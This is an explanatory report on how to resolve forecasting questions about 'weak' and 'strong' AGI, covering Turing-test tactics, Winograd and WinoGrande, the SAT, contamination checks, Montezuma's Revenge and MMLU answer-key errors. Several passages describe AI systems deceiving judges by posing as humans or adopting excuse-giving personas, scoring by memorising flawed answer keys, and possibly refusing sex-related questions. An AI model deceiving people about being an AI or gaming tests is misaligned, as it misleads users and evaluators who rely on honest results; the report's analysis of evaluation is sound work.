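An informed judge could use an even simpler tactic than counting words, which is to ask for something chatbots refuse to provide. A commenter on one of the Metaculus questions observed that any mainstream chatbot would fail, however intelligent, because a judge could ask it how to make chemical weapons. The chatbot would respond with a stiff lecture about its principles. A judge who has used chatbots will recognise the lecture, because people who refuse such requests tend to sound puzzled or amused instead.

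This objection applies to products as companies release them, not to what the underlying models can do. Jones and Bergen got commercial models to claim to be human with only a prompt, and a developer could train a model to refuse dangerous requests as a person would. But the questions resolve only when someone has built such a system. A company may see little benefit in training a model to hide that it is an AI, and some risk to its reputation. The component could therefore stay unmet for years after the ability exists, and forecasters who consider only ability will give dates that are too early.

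Refusals could also tempt a question writer to ban provocative questions, and the first Loebner contest shows the risk of doing so. When Shieber asked the winning programmer how to unmask the program, the programmer suggested typing gibberish and checking whether it was repeated later. The contest's ban on trickery had ruled this out, protecting the program from the most obvious way to expose it. Typing nonsense was still among the most effective tactics three decades later.

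Knowing too much can also give a machine away. Steve Worswick, who created Mitsuku, said that a chatbot asked for the population of Norway sounds more human if it answers "no idea" than if it gives the exact figure, though only the figure is useful. At the 1991 contest, three judges mistook a human, the Shakespeare enthusiast Cynthia Clay, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare. In the GPT-4.5 study, judges who chose a witness as human because it lacked some knowledge were among the most accurate. Jones called the test "a game about lying", and Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won because they made mistakes like a human would.

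The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) concludes that the Turing test requires deception and discourages highly intelligent behaviour. For short tests with lay judges, the win rates largely support this. The same model, GPT-4.5, doubled its win rate from 36% to 73% when prompted to play a character. Without that prompt, it did not score significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks can't fully explain the results, because the machine has to seem more human than about half of the real people it competes with. That is true, but a machine playing an introverted teenager doesn't have to say much in five minutes of small talk.

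A machine might choose a character that excuses its failures, a trick Shieber calls "PARRY's finesse", after a 1970s program that simulated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, because a paranoid patient might also give evasive and irrelevant answers. So expert judges are not a complete defence against the trick. Kurzweil's rules explicitly allow both the computer and the humans to invent a past, and neither bundle seems to forbid it.

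A two-hour test with determined judges makes it harder for a machine to excuse poor answers by posing as, say, a shy student. A shy student can still learn a new game during the conversation, explain a joke, or work through an unfamiliar problem, and the judge can keep returning to whatever went badly. The machine therefore needs real ability as well as a persona. Maintaining the persona is also quite demanding in the strong bundle, because a system that averages 90% across MMLU's 57 subjects has to avoid showing knowledge of the subjects its character would know nothing about.

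Rahimov and colleagues suggest letting both sides use the internet and other AI systems, and choosing humans who are experts in their field. That would remove much of this burden, because an exact figure for the population of Norway would no longer reveal which participant is the machine. Kurzweil's rules, by contrast, exclude any human who has help from machine intelligence, even an external computer. That made sense in 2002, when the aim was to compare a machine with an unaided person. A question writer who cares more about a system's ability than about how well it imitates a person would do better to let the humans use these tools.

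## Judging the Winograd and SAT components

The Winograd and SAT components look easier to settle than a Turing test, because each has a numerical pass mark and neither requires recruiting judges. AI systems reached both pass marks years ago. People dispute the conditions attached to them, such as which Winograd questions count as "robust" and what the system was trained on.

### How a Winograd schema works

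A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs in 2010 as a better test of understanding than the Turing test.

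Using pairs makes the test harder to game. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. A program that always chose the nearest noun would be right about only one sentence in each pair, so it would average 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque also ruled out sentences in which common word associations give the answer away.

That rule was hard to follow. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, managed about three an hour, and the set that researchers usually report on has only 273 sentences. Later researchers found that simple associations could solve 37 of them. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired, which is easy to resolve by association because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees.

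The best program at the 2016 contest scored 58%. By November 2019 a language model had scored 90.1% on the 273 sentences. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making machines understand language. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's creators, concluded that Hofstadter was right.

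### How WinoGrande filters out shortcuts

For *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues began by paying online workers to write pairs of sentences, with randomly chosen how-to articles as prompts to vary the topics. The workers wrote 77,000 questions, and three other workers checked each one. The researchers kept about 53,000, accepting a question only if most of the checkers got it right, the answer was unambiguous and the words next to the pronoun did not give it away.

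The researchers then used an algorithm called AfLite to find patterns that people miss. They trained a language model, RoBERTa, on 6,000 of the questions and then discarded those questions. They used the trained model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers. They trained 64 simple classifiers on these lists, each on a random 10,000 questions, and had each classifier predict the answers to the rest. If at least 75% of the predictions for a question were right, the question probably contained a shortcut. AfLite deleted the 500 most predictable of these questions and repeated the process until fewer than 500 reached the 75% threshold. This left 12,282 questions.

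In one of the deleted questions, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A program can pick the balls by matching the positive word "exciting" to the toy the monkey loves, which requires no knowledge of monkeys or toys.

AfLite filtering sometimes deleted only one sentence of a pair, so about a third of the remaining questions have no twin to cancel out the gains from simple tricks. Kocijan and colleagues also think that many of the crowd-written sentences fall well short of Levesque's rules.

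The weak question requires that humans also reach 90%. The human score on WinoGrande is 94.0%, but this does not establish that one typical person reaches 90%, because Sakaguchi and colleagues took the majority answer of three workers for each question. If the workers made mistakes independently, individuals who were right only 85% of the time would produce a majority score of 94%. Their mistakes probably clustered on badly written questions, in which case individuals did better than 85%.

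### When did AI reach 90%?

The table compares scores on the original schemas and on WinoGrande. RoBERTa, T5 and UNICORN had extra training on such questions, while GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 were given at most a few dozen examples in the prompt.

| System | Date | Original schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | November 2019 | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| T5 | 2020 | – | 84.6% |
| GPT-3, one example | 2020 | 89.7% | 73.2% |
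| GPT-3, several examples | 2020 | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| UNICORN | 2021 | – | 91.2% |
| PaLM | 2022 | – | 85.1% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 87.5% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 2023 | 88% (sample of 100) | 80.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 76% (sample of 100) | 83.7% |

If the original schemas count as a robust version, AI met the pass mark in November 2019. If only WinoGrande counts, AI met it in 2021, when UNICORN, a version of Google's T5 trained for common-sense benchmarks, scored 91.2%. If the system also has to be a general-purpose model without special training, AI had still not met it by March 2023, when GPT-4 fell 2.5 points short.

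The original schemas do not fit the word "robust" well. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's LLaMA 1 30B answered 92% of a sample of 100 original schemas correctly, but only 62% of the reworded versions. Because the criteria name WinoGrande, 2021 is the best-supported date for meeting the Winograd component alone. UNICORN could not have helped resolve the whole question, though, because it was a specialist system and could not have met the unified-system clause.

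The quoted criteria don't specify whether special training is allowed, which matters a lot. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on WinoGrande after training on about 41,000 of its questions, but only 50.4%, no better than guessing, after training on 160.

A resolver also needs to know who ran the test and on which questions. WinoGrande's creators keep the answers to the final test set private, so researchers often use a separate validation set with public answers. Gevers and colleagues found it unclear which set developers had used. Google reported 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B, but Gevers and colleagues measured 66%. They measured 74% for the smaller 9B version, so their set-up probably lowered the larger model's score.

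### The claim that GPT-3 passed

People often credit GPT-3 with passing the Winograd component. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) repeats the claim in its summary of a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, which credits different models with different components. The article attributes the GPT-3 result to researchers at the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's WinoGrande paper reported a 90% result, but for RoBERTa, and it came out before GPT-3.

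*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports scores below 90% on both data sets. On the original schemas, GPT-3 scored between 88.3% and 89.7%, depending on the number of examples in the prompt. The higher figure is 245 correct answers out of 273, one short of the pass mark. With so few questions, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so GPT-3 and RoBERTa were effectively tied. GPT-3's best score on WinoGrande was only 77.7%. The claim is therefore roughly right for the original schemas but wrong for WinoGrande, the data set that the criteria name.

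### GPT-4 and the SAT

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, at about the 89th percentile, well above the required 75th percentile (600 points in 2016). On score alone, GPT-4 therefore passed in March 2023. GPT-3.5, the previous model, scored 590, at about the 70th percentile.

GPT-4 did not take the exam in the way the criteria describe. OpenAI included an image only when a question needed one, rather than showing the model whole pages as images. The prompt also contained worked answers from a similar exam. A version of GPT-4 that could not see images received a meaningless file name in place of each diagram and scored 690. The result is therefore strong evidence of the model's mathematical ability but provides very little evidence about whether it could read an exam page.

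The exam may also have been too recent, since the criteria call for a paper from about 2015 to 2020. OpenAI took its exams from recent official papers or from practice books for 2022 and 2023, and did not specify which it used for SAT mathematics.

*Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o answered 47 of 54 mathematics questions correctly on an official SAT practice test. That test had two modules per subject, a format the SAT adopted after 2020, so this result does not fit the criteria either. Anyone with a scanned SAT from 2018 and access to a current model could supply the missing evidence in an afternoon, at least for the versions without a limit on training data.

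### The 75th percentile is not 75% correct

A percentile is a rank among test takers, not a share of correct answers. For example, GPT-4 answered 51 of the full exam's 58 questions correctly, or 88%, which converted to 710 points, at about the 91st percentile. The headline score of 700 is OpenAI's more cautious estimate, which leaves out questions that might have been in the model's training data.

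Blockchain.News reports "approximately 75% SAT accuracy by GPT-4", which misstates both the pass mark and the result. The same article calls the requirement a "75 percent threshold" and puts GPT-4 at the 93rd percentile in mathematics, but that was its rank in reading and writing.

The confusion may arise because 600 happens to be 75% of 800. But SAT section scores start at 200, so 600 is two-thirds of the way up the scale. Neither fraction is the share of questions a student got right.

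Researchers make similar mistakes. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* compares GPT-4o's 87.04% of correct answers with "87.50%" for GPT-4, which is GPT-4's scaled score of 700 divided by the maximum of 800, and concludes that GPT-4o did slightly worse. GPT-4 passes on any of these readings. For a weaker model, the choice of reading could change whether it passes, because the number of correct answers needed for 600 points varies between versions of the test.

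### How researchers test for contamination

Contamination matters because a model may score well by remembering the answers. The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions, remove from the test any that appear there, and see whether the score drops.

OpenAI's researchers flagged any question that shared a run of 13 words with GPT-3's training data. They had meant to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. The search flagged 45% of the original Winograd schemas. The researchers checked the matches and confirmed that 132 schemas were in the data, though in a different format from the test. GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the unflagged schemas.

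OpenAI used a slightly different search for GPT-4. It removed spaces and symbols, took three random strings of 50 characters from each question, and looked for them in the training data. Four of the 58 SAT questions matched. GPT-4 answered all four correctly, but this is weak evidence of memorisation because it also answered 87% of the other questions correctly. A model with that accuracy would get all four right about 57% of the time.

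Searches like this miss questions with slightly different wording, and they can flag a question whose answer never appeared in the data. A match does not necessarily help the model. On the LSAT, the American law school admissions test, 39% of the questions matched, but GPT-4 scored 64% on those and 84% on the rest.

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they have to look for indirect signs of memorisation. Gevers and colleagues reworded WinoGrande's validation questions so that the missing word came at the end. A model that understood the questions should do about as well on the new versions, but all ten models in the main comparison did worse. LLaMA 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. On a sample of the original Winograd schemas, it fell from 88% to 66%. Memorisation could explain the larger drop, because the original schemas appear widely online, and RedPajama,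 a public training dataset, contains 58% of them.

Memorisation cannot explain all of the drop. Pythia 12B fell from 63% to 52% on the validation questions, even though none of them appeared in its public training data. Gevers and colleagues suspect their scoring method contributed. The usual method fills the blank with each option and compares the probability the model gives to the words that follow. When the blank is at the end, no words follow it, so they had to compare the probabilities of the options themselves. Their results are a good reason to doubt high scores on the original schemas, but much weaker evidence about WinoGrande or about the best models of 2026, which are far stronger than any they tested.

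### The limit of ten SAT exams

The rule about SAT exams in the training data is harder to apply than an ordinary contamination check. OpenAI's search could show whether GPT-4 had seen one particular exam. The rule covers every SAT exam, so someone would have to search for all the papers and practice tests in circulation. It is also unclear what counts as an exam, since a model might have seen hundreds of separate questions on tutoring websites but never a complete paper.

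Only the developer can run this search, and OpenAI declined to describe how it built GPT-4's training data, citing competition and safety. It did disclose adding problems from two mathematics data sets, GSM-8K and MATH, which the rule permits. The number of SAT exams in the data remains unknown.

Developers have little reason to keep the number of SAT exams in their training data below ten. A trader on the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* guessed that all current language models had trained on SAT questions, and that nobody would remove the questions just to satisfy Metaculus. The market's creator had decided to rely on expert consensus instead of the strict criteria.

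A resolver who applies the limit strictly therefore cannot say that GPT-4 met the SAT component, though it was plainly good enough at mathematics in March 2023. The same applies to any later model whose developer keeps its training data secret. A credible statement from the developer or an outside audit of the data would settle the question.

A question writer could avoid the problem by requiring an exam first published after the developer finished collecting training data. The model could not have memorised that exam, and outsiders could check the dates. This would not stop a developer from training a model on hundreds of older exams, which the limit may also have been meant to prevent. The solution wouldn't work for the weak question anyway, because that question accepts only old exams.

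### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

WinoGrande was still in use in 2025, mainly in research and for smaller open models. Gevers and colleagues say it is often used to evaluate new language models, though the newest model they list a score for is Gemma 2, from 2024. The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely used ranking by the AI company Hugging Face, also included WinoGrande, but that version has since been archived. By 2025 and 2026, leading developers seem to have largely replaced both WinoGrande and the SAT with harder tests in their announcements. In March 2026, people debating the weak bundle were still citing GPT-3 for the Winograd component and GPT-4 for the SAT.

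Newer scores are almost certainly missing because people have little interest in running the test, not because models lack the ability to pass it. Flawed questions would not keep a good model below the pass mark on WinoGrande either. Gevers and colleagues rejected 82 of the 1,267 validation questions as defective, and a model that got only those wrong would still score 93.5%.

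## Judging the Montezuma's Revenge component

*Montezuma's Revenge* is the only test in the weak bundle that a system has to learn by practising, and the criteria require the system to explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play. For years, programs built for Atari games could explore most of the rooms but needed far more practice than that. General-purpose models need much less, but they often choose their moves while the game is paused, and their training data probably explained how to win.

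### Why early programs scored nothing

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores the first points by picking up a key. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), reaching the key requires the player to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump to avoid an enemy and climb a third ladder. The player then has to go back and open one of two doors. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) describes the game as having three levels, each with 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid.

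In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to points. DQN, an early reinforcement learning program from the AI lab DeepMind, used the screen image to estimate how many future points each action would bring. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one in case something else worked better. This works in a game like *Breakout*, where even a player moving at random sometimes hits the ball. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, random moves almost never reach the key, so DQN had no points to learn from. Its score was still 0 after 200 million frames of play.

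### How later programs explored

One solution was to reward the program for finding something new as well as for scoring points. After 50 million frames in the 2016 experiments, DQN had seen two rooms, but a version with a bonus for rarely seen situations had seen 15.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses a different bonus. One neural network, with random settings that never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions are worse for unfamiliar screens, so the program uses the size of the error to measure how new a screen is. The paper's best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

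*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) suggests that such bonuses have two weaknesses. A program can use up the novelty in one area, wander off, and lose the ability to return to a promising spot. Even if it can still retrace the route, its random exploratory moves may kill its character on the way. The Go-Explore algorithm therefore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and how it reached them. It picks one, goes straight back to it, makes random moves from there, and adds any new situation to the archive. To decide what counts as new, the basic version shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and compares the results.

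The first phase produces a list of moves that works only if the game behaves identically every time. In the second phase, a neural network trains on the best routes with some randomness added, starting near the end of each route and working backwards. The final networks finished level 1 in 99.8% of tests. In another version, hand-written code gave the archive the character's position, the room, the level and the keys held. Networks trained on those routes averaged 666,474 points. The best game reached 18 million points, compared with a human record of 1.2 million.

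Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was less specialised, because DeepMind trained it on each of 57 Atari games with the same settings. It learns 32 ways of playing, which range from heavy exploration to purely seeking points, and a controller picks among them based on which has recently scored best. Agent57 was the first such system to beat the standard human score on all 57 games, but *Montezuma's Revenge* was among the last games where it did so.

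### What 100 hours of play allows

At the original Atari console's 60 frames a second, the limit is 21.6 million frames. Most of these programs choose an action every fourth frame, which gives them 5.4 million decisions. The table converts published frame counts into hours at the same rate. The scores for Agent57 and MEME, its more efficient successor, come from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022).

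| System | Result | Frames | Hours of play | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 points | 200 million | 926 | 9 |
| DQN with exploration bonus | 15 rooms | 50 million | 231 | 2.3 |
| Random network distillation | Often 22 rooms; occasionally finishes level 1 | 1.97 billion in most runs | 9,120 | 91 |
| Go-Explore, first phase | Finishes level 1 in 57 of 100 runs | 640 million on average | 2,963 | 30 |
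| Go-Explore with hand-written code, first phase | Finishes level 1 | 57.6 million on average | 267 | 2.7 |
| Go-Explore with hand-written code, first phase | Finishes level 3 | 173 million on average | 801 | 8 |
| Agent57 | 8,666 points | 90 billion | 416,667 | 4,167 |
| MEME | 2,863 points | 200 million | 926 | 9 |
| MEME | 12,437 points | 1 billion | 4,630 | 46 |

None of these systems stayed within the limit. Agent57's 90 billion frames amount to more than 47 years of continuous play. MEME was far more efficient, but after 926 hours of play it scored less than the usual human benchmark of 4,753 points.

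Go-Explore's 267 hours, though seemingly close to the limit, leave out two large amounts of play. The second phase, which trains a reliable player from the fragile route found in the first, took over four billion more frames. Go-Explore also returned to earlier situations by loading a saved copy of the game, which Ecoffet and colleagues estimate cut the play it needed by at least a factor of ten. Someone with an Atari console would have to replay the game from the beginning each time.

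Frame counts can also mislead a resolver because some researchers count every frame, while others count only those on which the program acts. If a paper reports 20 million frames of the second kind, the system has played 80 million frames, or 370 hours. The limit depends on the assumed speed too. *AtariBench*, by Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026), gives the speed of the standard Atari emulator (software that imitates the console) as 30 frames a second, which would halve the limit to 10.8 million frames. The console's own speed is the better reading of "real-time play", though every system in the table fails at either speed.

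Researchers had little reason to aim for the weak question's limit of 100 hours, which falls between the amounts of play they commonly test. One popular benchmark for fast learning allows only 400,000 frames, or just under two hours, and Kapturowski and colleagues doubt that any program could learn much about the hardest games in that time. Other researchers commonly test at 200 million frames or more.

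### General-purpose models try the game

A language model that can read images starts with an advantage over DQN, because it has already learned what keys and ladders are for. At first this didn't help much. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the game without training it first. The model correctly identified getting the key as the goal, but consistently failed to carry out the moves.

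In 2025 a blogger tested Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites through their visual interface, on a simple platform game. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* presents the result as evidence that AI had satisfied the *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion "per its original intention", but the game was not *Montezuma's Revenge*. The blogger had made it with another AI model, using objects that Operator would easily recognise. Impressively, Operator worked out how to use a grappling tool with little explanation. It then got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see itself moving up, and finished only after the blogger told it to keep pressing the button.

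The blogger thought that Operator had the reasoning ability for the real game, and that its poor vision and clumsy control were side issues. These weaknesses are hard to set aside because the criteria require the system to learn from the screen. The blogger also conceded that the real game's visual and movement demands seemed far beyond Operator. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Operator would have failed the component than that it deserved to pass.

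In September 2026 Joey Krug released a video of GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, playing the real game through level 3, a far stronger result than Operator's. Ecoffet and colleagues treat finishing level 3 as effectively finishing the whole game, because the later levels are nearly identical. The run seems to show more ability than the component requires, but game footage is only partial evidence of whether it meets the written conditions.

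### Did Astra explore all 24 rooms?

A player who heads for the exit can finish a level without visiting every room. Level 1 has four keys and six doors, so every player has to leave some doors shut. The natural reading of the criterion is that the system must visit all 24 rooms of one level, though not necessarily in a single game.

This is the easiest condition to check. Anyone with an uncut recording and a map can tick off the rooms. Researchers have also been reading the current room number from the game's memory since at least 2016, and a tester can log it without showing it to the model. If Astra missed a few rooms on its way through three levels, it could probably find them in another run with instructions to visit every room.

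Counting rooms is also safer than using scores or levels. In 51 of the 57 Go-Explore runs that finished level 1, the highest-scoring route used a bug that let the player stay in the treasure room, where valuable gems kept appearing. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, describes another bug in the emulator that stops a player on the last life from reaching the next level. Neither bug affects a count of the rooms visited on level 1.

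### Did it use only the screen and the standard controls?

A recording of the screen doesn't show what else the model received. Language models play through a harness, a program that sends them images and turns their answers into button presses. Harnesses often add help. Fu and colleagues built one that describes each game's goal and controls, and reports in words when the model gains points or loses a life. They found that this text could help models recover after missing a change on the screen.

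A strict resolver would reject even that. It seems reasonable to allow an explanation of the buttons, since a human player gets a manual, but not coordinates, room numbers or a list of nearby enemies, which the model should have to work out from the screen. The hand-written code in Go-Explore's first phase fails that standard, even though it extracted everything from the screen and the final networks saw only pixels.

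The condition on controls depends mainly on whether the model could save and reload the game. An Atari joystick has no button for this, and reloading after each mistake removes most of the difficulty of a long route. To check both conditions, a resolver would need Krug's harness code and a log of everything that passed between the harness and the model.

### Does time spent thinking count?

Testers can pause the emulator while a model processes its next move, and they often do. Fu and colleagues paused all 20 of their games during each decision. When someone using the name CozyBlaze had Astra play the puzzle game *Portal*, Notebookcheck reported that the game froze whenever the model needed time to reason.

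Pauses can make a large difference. In Fu and colleagues' set-up, a model can choose up to ten actions at once, which cover one second of play. If it thought for ten seconds before each batch, 100 hours on the clock would contain only about nine hours of play.

The wording favours counting only the amount of play. The limit is the "equivalent" of 100 hours in real time, which suggests converting the play into hours at normal speed, however long the experiment took. Reinforcement learning programs strengthen the case for this reading because they play much faster than real time. The first phase of the basic Go-Explore took an average of 10.8 hours on one machine to finish level 1, and the second phase took 2.4 days. If its exploration runs ran in parallel, the two phases took about 68 hours in total, for billions of frames of play. If the limit meant hours on the clock, Go-Explore would have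 met it in early 2019, before the question existed.

A resolver should leave out the time a system spends paused, but include every failed attempt. If Krug's video shows the last of many runs, the relevant figure is the total for all of them. One objection to leaving out pauses is that a human player can't stop to think before every jump, so "real-time play" could mean that the system has to keep up with the game. Pausing does make the game easier, because it removes the pressure on reflexes. But the condition limits how much practice a system may have, and it would be an odd way to set a speed requirement. Pausing alone also doesn't make a model good at Atari games. Even with pauses, the models that Fu and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often misjudged which way objects were moving.

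### Is a model that has read the walkthrough learning?

The word "learn" is the hardest to apply. *Montezuma's Revenge* is famous, so training data drawn from a large share of the internet almost certainly includes descriptions of its rooms. A walkthrough shows where to go when the game gives no points, the problem that defeated DQN. Researchers usually treat success with such help as a different achievement. Burda and colleagues stress that their program had no demonstrations to copy, and Ecoffet and colleagues keep programs that learned from human players separate when they compare results.

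Still, the criteria do not forbid a system from having read about the game. Some versions of the weak question limit the number of SAT exams in the training data, but the game component has no similar limit. People who learn the game may use a guide too. And reading about the game is clearly not enough to play it, since GPT-4o had presumably seen much of the same material and couldn't get the first key. A model that starts with a walkthrough, fails at the jumps, notices why and improves is learning to play in the ordinary sense, even if it only keeps notes and its network never changes.

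Hidden practice would be a more serious problem. If OpenAI had trained Astra on Atari games, the hours it spent on *Montezuma's Revenge* should count towards the 100, just as they do for DQN. Only the developer can supply that figure. A model that plays well from its first attempt may therefore have needed no practice or have had thousands of hours of it.

A system could also finish the game by replaying a memorised list of button presses, because without added randomness the game responds to the same presses in the same way every time. Ecoffet and colleagues guarded against this in their final tests by having the program wait for a random number of frames at the start, and by making the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The quoted criteria require neither precaution, but a tester could easily add both.

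Rearranging the rooms would be a better check, because neither a walkthrough nor earlier practice would give away the route. Astra would probably cope, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels in unfamiliar games. For the weak question, a rearranged game could only be supporting evidence, because the criteria specify the original game. A new question could instead require an unpublished game, state the limit in frames, and specify whether the system may pause.

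## Judging the academic knowledge and programming components

No published score seems to fully meet the MMLU or APPS component of the strong bundle. These should be the easiest components to judge, because anyone can download the questions, software marks the answers, and the pass marks are exact numbers. But one MMLU subject has such a poor answer key that a test-taker who answered every question correctly would almost certainly fail it, and developers seem to have lost interest in APPS before anyone reported a score of 90%.

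### The two MMLU pass marks

Each MMLU question has four options, and a system gets a point for picking the one in the answer key. University students collected the questions from free online sources. The test set has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), online workers with no special training got 34.5% right. The paper estimates that experts would get just under 90%. This estimate uses the 95th percentile of human test takers where the original exams had such data, and an educated guess where they did not.

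The minimum of 75% in every subject prevents a system from passing with a zero in one of them. The required average of 90% would not prevent this by itself, since a system that scored 92% in 56 subjects and zero in the other would still average 90.4%.

It is not entirely clear how to take the average. Quotations of the criteria refer to the mean "across all tasks", which suggests that every subject counts equally. But a tester could instead pool all the questions, and professional law, with 1,534 questions, would then count about 15 times as much as a subject with 100. A system that scores 76% in professional law and 91% in every other subject would pass if averaged by subject (90.7%) but fail if averaged by question (89.4%).

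AI had reached the 90% average by June 2024 at the latest. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the model scored 90.4% when it saw five example questions and reasoned step by step. Without the reasoning, it scored 88.7%. The higher figure should count, because the quoted criteria don't forbid reasoning and human test takers reason too.

The minimum score is harder to check because developers usually publish only the average. The best evidence comes from researchers who were looking for mistakes in the test.

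### Errors in the answer key

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject. The experts decided whether each question was clearly worded, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key matched it. The researchers call the result MMLU-Redux and estimate from it that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are flawed.

The flaws are spread unevenly across subjects. Nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had none in the sample. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were flawed, and 33 of those had the wrong answer in the key. For example, one key marks sending the American army to West Africa as the correct way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Many of the wrong keys belong to easy questions, so Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when the students' software extracted them from the source,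 usually a textbook. In college chemistry, the software sometimes turned part of a long question into option A and dropped option D.

Gema and colleagues also compared ten leading models of the time on the five subjects in the table. The scores for all questions come from HELM, a public leaderboard.

| Subject | Flawed questions per 100 | Best model, all questions | Best model, sound questions only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sound questions only |
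|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 60% | 93% | 60% | 91% |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 93% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| College chemistry | 25 | 65% | 76% | 59% | 73% |
| Professional law | 18 | 75% | 77% | 75% | 77% |
| Human sexuality | 17 | 94% | 98% | 94% | 98% |

All ten models scored below the minimum in both virology and college chemistry, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although its leaderboard scores come from a different run than the one in which Anthropic measured 90.4%. Step-by-step reasoning might have raised its chemistry score, but it could not have helped much in virology, where the main problem is the answer key.

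### Why a flawless answerer fails virology

A system that always picks the true answer still loses a point wherever the answer key is wrong, so it cannot reach 75% in a subject where the answer key is wrong on more than a quarter of the questions.

In the virology sample, the answer key is wrong for 33 of the 100 questions, so a model that knew every correct answer could score at most 67%, and only if its answers matched the key on all the other flawed questions. More realistically, it would get the 43 sound questions, the 16 with unclear wording or options, about half of the four with more than one right option, and one of the four with none, which comes to 62%. The best models of 2024 scored 60%, so they were already close to the limit.

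The sample covered 100 of the subject's 166 questions, and the other 66 could conceivably be much better. A system needs 125 right answers to reach 75%, so it can still get there with 41 wrong keys. But if the whole subject had only 41, a random sample of 100 would include 33 or more of them about 0.2% of the time. The experts could also be wrong about some of the keys, since they agreed with one another less in virology than in chemistry or formal logic. They would have to be wrong about at least eight of the 33 to raise the highest possible score on the sample to 75%.

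A system starting from 62% can still pass if it chooses the wrong answers that match the key on 13 of the 33 miskeyed questions. It would most likely do so by having memorised the key through contamination, which may already happen in other subjects. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found models that did as well on flawed questions as on sound ones, or better. A virology score above 75% would therefore be a reason to suspect contamination rather than to credit the system.

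The margin is smaller for college chemistry, where the experts checked all 100 questions and found 21 wrong answers in the key, so a system that answered every question correctly would score at most 79%. The errors don't similarly threaten the average, because a system that got every sound MMLU question right and every flawed one wrong would score about 93.5%.

The question writer could not have known any of this when setting the strong bundle's floor, because MMLU-Redux came out years later. Read literally, the criteria now reward memorising errors in the answer key. A sensible resolver would leave out the flawed questions or correct the key, and publish the scores with and without that change.

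Even on sound questions, none of the ten models reached 75% in all five subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short only in chemistry, and the three models that reached 75% in chemistry all fell short in law. Current models are much stronger and would very probably reach 75% in every subject on a corrected test, but nobody seems to have published the subject scores that would confirm this.

Whoever produces those scores will have to run the test carefully, because a technical fault in one subject out of 57 is enough to fail a system. Gema and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly answered 91% of all the human sexuality questions but only 43% of those without errors. These figures can't come from the same set of answers, because GPT-4 would then have made more mistakes on part of the test than on the whole test. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37% on all the questions and 94% on those without errors. A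 plausible cause is that the models, or filters around them, sometimes refused to answer questions about sex.

### What APPS requires

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) collects 10,000 problems from programming websites and sets aside half for testing. That half has 1,000 introductory problems, 3,000 interview problems and 1,000 competition problems. An introductory problem might involve counting the vowels in a piece of text. Interview problems are meant to resemble questions in technical job interviews, and need a less obvious algorithm or a data structure such as a tree. Competition problems are at the level of the most advanced school and university contests.

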